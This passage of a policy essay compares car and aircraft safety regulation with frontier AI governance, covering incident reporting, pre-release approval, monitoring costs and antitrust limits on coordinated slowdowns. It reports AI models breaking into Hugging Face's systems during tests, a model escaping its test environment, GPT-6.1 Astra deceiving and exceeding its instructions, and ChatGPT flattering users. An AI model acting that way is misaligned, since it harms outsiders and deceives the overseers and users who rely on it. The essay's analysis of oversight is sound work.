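Bauranov also wants NHTSA to define standard incident categories, collect near-miss reports, and publish independent investigations of the most important failures. Replaying a robotaxi's camera footage and logs is much easier than searching the seabed for an aircraft's recorders. But NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, and it would need engineers who could judge whether a company's proof was sound.

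The immediate gain from sharing might be small, because Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides and so has most of the experience. Companies just starting out have the most to gain, because they could avoid repeating Waymo's mistakes. Waymo would bear much of the burden of discovering those mistakes, while its rivals would benefit from the lessons, much as Boeing benefited from the Comet. A deadline also cannot make an unsolved problem solvable. For construction zones, the useful part of Bauranov's plan would be requiring companies to prove that their fixes work, a requirement California has now imposed through Waymo's permits.

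NHTSA has begun to treat some failures as industry-wide problems. In July 2026 it asked all self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency backed the request with meetings rather than issuing a directive with a deadline.

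NHTSA is also planning binding requirements for how driverless cars behave, with tests that every maker would have to pass. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The same programme would remove rules written for human drivers, such as those requiring brake pedals and mirrors. Standard tests would help with known problems, but a directive could address a new problem much faster. Federal standards can take years to come into force, and carmakers have until at least 2029 to comply with the automatic braking rule of 2024.

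### The cost of delay

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that rules that slow down robotaxis could lead to more road deaths if human drivers are more dangerous than the robotaxis. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created national rules for driverless cars and overridden some state laws. Both failed after opposition from safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, and Frazier and Thierer believe that earlier adoption would have saved many of them.

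The bills would probably have saved few lives. Robotaxis had driven only about 200 million miles in total by early 2026. Even if the bills had increased that tenfold, robotaxis could have prevented at most about 22 deaths, the number expected from human drivers over 2 billion miles at the 2025 rate. To save thousands, robotaxis would have had to replace a large share of all driving, and no company had the technology to do that in 2017. There was also no good evidence then that driverless cars were safer than human drivers, and Uber's fatal crash happened a year later.

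The argument is much stronger now, at least for Waymo on city streets. By Waymo's own figures, its cars prevent about three crashes with injuries for every million miles they drive in place of people. A rule that kept 100 million miles of this driving off the road for a year would therefore allow about 310 more of these crashes. But Waymo's record doesn't show that Tesla's cars are equally safe, so a law that let every company expand at the same speed could put dangerous cars on the road along with safe ones.

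Frazier and Thierer want national rules because they think differing state laws hold companies back. Bauranov wants them for the opposite reason, and believes that states compete to attract companies by asking little of them, so the weakest rules become the national minimum. In 2026 Texas introduced new safety rules for driverless cars, while a bill to allow driverless cars in Washington, D.C. stalled in committee amid arguments over jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Members of the House of Representatives are again working on a federal law.

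California's freeway ban avoids much of the harm that Frazier and Thierer describe. It stopped Waymo's cars from driving on freeways, where they kept failing, but let them continue on city streets, where the evidence that they are safer than human drivers is strongest.

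## What the cases can and cannot tell us about frontier AI developers

California could keep Waymo off its freeways because a robotaxi company needs a state permit to operate. No American law requires a similar permit before a company releases a frontier AI model. Several writers have drawn different lessons from the history of cars and aircraft about what should fill that gap.

### Four lessons from the same history

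In April 2026 Arbel wrote that American AI "needs its Volvo moment". In Arbel's telling, Volvo gave away its seat belt design, trusted customers to care about safety, and won a lasting reputation. Arbel therefore argues that governments should reward AI companies for safety instead of relying on orders and fines, and proposes tax credits for safety research, a tax break for customers who buy certified AI services, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal.

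Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered tax credits for work on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credits changed how they spent it. AI companies may need a similar incentive. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, according to Arbel, gave the team only 1% or 2%.

Volvo's record supports Arbel's argument less than Arbel suggests. Most rivals ignored its belt for at least five years, and government rules did more than the patent to spread it. Arbel also admits that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt. Volvo could show that its belt worked, whereas scores on many AI safety tests rise simply because a model is more capable. A tax credit could therefore pay companies for research they would have done anyway. Arbel replies that companies would gain little by disguising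 ordinary research as safety work, but the credit could still be wasted on companies that claim it honestly.

Arbel, a law professor, co-wrote the tax proposal and so has a professional stake in it but no obvious commercial one. Arbel's case for rewards was also partly political, because Arbel saw little support in Washington for mandates. That assessment looked less certain by the end of the year, after members of Congress had proposed several mandates.

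In June 2026, Amodei compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. He proposed that independent testers examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

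Amodei runs Anthropic, which has published a bill along these lines and promised substantial money to promote it. Testing costs burden small companies most, so the law could protect Anthropic from newcomers. It would also let officials block Anthropic's own models, which is a real risk for the company to accept.

The FAA's history supports Amodei's plan only in part. The agency approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding it, partly because Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Private testers would face a similar conflict of interest if AI companies chose and paid them.

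Amodei also allows that AI may come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reports that Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble". In the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler accepts that a race to the top helps but wants minimum safety practices for every developer, citing the 17 months between Anthropic publishing a safety framework and Meta doing so. That is quick by carmakers' standards but slow for an industry that replaces its products several times a year, and publishing a framework is easier than following it. The car cases support Adler's point about the slowest firm, since even carmakers that had promised to fit automatic braking often waited until the final year to do it.

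In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They agree that races to the bottom are common but think industry-specific rules end them, so the car regulator should handle AI in cars and the FAA should handle AI in aircraft. They have no AI company to promote, but they are defending the thesis that AI is a normal technology that will take decades to change the economy, and their advice follows from it. They expect the danger to come mainly from how people use AI, and they expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

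An incident in the summer of 2026 counts against that expectation. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Fortune (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a model that OpenAI had not released and has since deactivated. The unreleased model was not in use in any bank, hospital or car, so no industry's regulator would have been watching it.

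### What customers can see, and who gets hurt

Buyers of AI can judge some kinds of safety better than buyers of cars can, because they use the product every day. In spring 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively. Users complained within days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to fix it quickly. But users had more trouble telling whether the fix had worked. Adler tested the chatbot again in May and called the results "extremely weird".

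Customers can notice a model's flattery in ordinary conversation, but they have no comparable way to find out whether it would help a stranger plan a biological attack, and few would pay more for one that refused. Customer demand is therefore likely to push AI companies to make their models reliable and pleasant to use, but to do much less about rare or hidden dangers.

Demand for safety is weaker still when the victim is not a customer. Hugging Face was attacked during a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, much as Uber's and Cruise's cars hit pedestrians who had not chosen to ride in them. As a technology company, Hugging Face could at least investigate the attack and publicise it, but a hospital or a small business might not discover what had happened.

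### Tracing a failure and surviving it

Aviation became safer largely because investigators could work out why an aircraft had crashed. OpenAI could likewise say which models had attacked Hugging Face. Harm is much harder to trace when a criminal splits a job into innocent-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. The attacker can ask a model to summarise a person's public profile, then separately ask it to write a friendly email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the victim sees only the email. If nobody can link the harm to a particular model, its maker won't lose customers or lawsuits over it.

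Learning from accidents also requires surviving the early ones. The two Comet crashes of 1954 killed 56 people, but the industry could still find the cause and redesign the aircraft. The Hugging Face breach was survivable too, and it led OpenAI to isolate its tests better. But Amodei worries that AI could help produce a biological weapon that threatens millions of people. Investigators could not use a few such attacks to improve the next model the way engineers used the Comet crashes.

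A good record is also weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. If each new frontier model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of releasing 30 models without one would be about 55% (0.98³⁰). The record would probably be perfect even though the risk was far too high. Waymo's serious crashes were also rare, but its cars drove hundreds of millions of miles, enough to estimate the crash rate. For AI catastrophes, regulators would have to rely on tests and smaller incidents.

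### Speed, copying and rivals beyond the rules

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Carmakers, by contrast, got more than five years to meet the 2024 automatic braking rule. An AI rule written around one model's design could be out of date before it took effect. A rule that requires a result, like the limit on how hard a steering column may strike a driver, should last longer.

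Some AI companies can also introduce safety improvements faster than carmakers can. A new safety device spreads only as people replace their old cars, but an AI company that runs its models on its own computers can update or withdraw a model for all its customers at once. Getting rival companies to act is then the slow part.

Rivals can copy many AI safety methods as easily as they could have copied Volvo's belt, but the methods can cost much more to use. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of what its models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing this requires at about 20%. A rival with the same number of computers could do about 20% more work by skipping the monitoring. A carmaker pays for a seat belt once per car, but an AI company pays for monitoring as long as the model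 runs, so it always has an incentive to stop.

The car and aircraft cases offer the least guidance on rivals that the rules cannot reach. Imported cars have to meet the same safety standards as American ones, because a regulator can stop a car at the border. In late October 2026, according to The Next Web, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, remove its safeguards or pass it on. An American regulator could not recall those copies the way NHTSA recalls cars, or switch them off as OpenAI did with its unnamed model.

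Arbel's answer is that American tax breaks for certified AI would give foreign companies a reason to qualify, just as American tax advantages for energy-efficient products led Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers to redesign their products. That might influence a foreign company that wants American business customers, but it would not affect a criminal who downloads a free model.

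### Who hears about an AI incident

AI companies have begun to share warnings, though mostly not in the way airlines do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement addresses the problem that kept United's warning from reaching TWA's pilots in 1974, but only among member companies, and it does not give the information to regulators or the public.

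California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some reports compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice published in 2025 sets out how signatories will do so.

| System | What it collects | Who sees it | Protection for those who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies | Depends on each company and local law |
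| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office; the public gets anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Companies may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities |
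| Aviation's ASRS | Mistakes and hazards, including near misses | NASA, then the public without identities | The FAA may not use the reports to punish people |

SB 53 and the EU code protect employees who report dangers at their company. ASRS also encourages people to report their own mistakes, which brings to light events that nobody else noticed. An AI engineer who accidentally gave a model too much access during a test has no equivalent national body to report this to in confidence.

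SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting. It counts the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company might therefore never have to tell California about a model that lied in its safety tests. The EU code is broader because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, for which an initial report is due within five days.

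The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is weaker than either. According to The Next Web's November article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, ten companies and six countries promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines, and a declaration of this kind gives no legal protection to employees who report problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

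Public databases cannot make up for missing reports. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies a press article and includes an AI-written summary. Such a monitor can collect what the press has already reported, but the most useful aviation reports describe close calls that never reached the news.

### Approval before release

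As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to aircraft certification, because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make the companies liable when their models harm outsiders in unintended ways.

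Aircraft are certified before they enter service, which makes sense because an aircraft in a hangar endangers very few people. The Hugging Face breach began inside OpenAI, before one of the models had reached any customer, so approval at release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A regulator that copied only the FAA's approval of finished designs would cover only public release. Evaluators inside the companies could watch the earlier stages, though the 737 MAX shows how much depends on what a company tells them.

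### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned October model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. No law required OpenAI to stop, so the decision is a useful case for studying why an AI company might give up a product for safety.

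OpenAI says the model failed its internal standards. Its researchers found the faults before any customer did, and the company's behaviour over the summer fits this explanation. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution: early evidence that the original Astra might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks.

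But outsiders could not check the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the time, and confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. De Havilland also set itself a higher standard than the law required, and sincerely believed that the Comet had met it.

Market pressure could also have led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want one that lies and exceeds its orders, so ordinary quality control might have stopped the model. OpenAI's treatment of the earlier Astra model is consistent with this explanation. Astra's main danger was that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws, which threatens outsiders more than customers, and OpenAI released it with restricted access. Customers would have noticed GPT-6.1's faults, and OpenAI cancelled it. The difference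 also has an innocent explanation, because limiting who can use a model is a sensible response to hacking but does little about a model that deceives everyone who uses it.

OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In August, competition had given OpenAI a reason not to pause, but it paused some work just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That gave them reasons both to release impressive models and to avoid a scandal.

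Expected regulation is the third possible motive. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the September announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The newspaper's report, not OpenAI, determined that timing, so Altman's own words are better evidence. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he said that the shift towards safety would have a cost, but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Robert McNamara reasoned similarly at Ford in 1956, when he warned that the government would step in if carmakers did nothing.

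Most likely, OpenAI's tests identified the problem, and customers and politicians made it easier for the company to act on the result. The decision shows that an AI company will sometimes hold back a model when the law doesn't require it. It is weak evidence that the company would do the same if customers loved the model, the model endangered only people other than its customers, and a rival had just released something better.

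### What antitrust law allows

An AI company that slows down would lose less ground to its competitors if they all slowed down together. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Altman wanted the industry to put competition aside on safety and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. But American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge many others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

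Safety does not fit easily into that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because, it said, cheap work could be dangerous. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was bad for the public.

The carmakers' agreements on pollution show roughly which kinds of cooperation competition law allows. European officials accepted a shared filler neck for exhaust fluid but fined companies for coordinating the size of the fluid tanks. By analogy, AI companies could probably share a test for deception or a warning about a new attack, but promising not to release a better model before a certain date would be much riskier legally.

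AI developers already face that risk. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation does not prove an agreement. Companies may each decide to slow down for their own reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disagreed about slowing down a month earlier.

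AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

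The suspicion is reasonable, because American carmakers were once accused of using joint research to delay pollution controls. But the two requests are compatible, since a company that fears falling behind if it is careful could sincerely want either a rule or an agreement that also binds its rivals.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge their plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive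 standards in the name of safety, and another thought binding regulation would be better than any agreement.

Regulation also avoids the legal problem. Carmakers did not have to agree among themselves on when to fit energy-absorbing steering columns, because the government had set the date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and also praises competition for driving progress. If a government adopted such standards, companies could keep competing above the minimum without having to promise one another to hold back.
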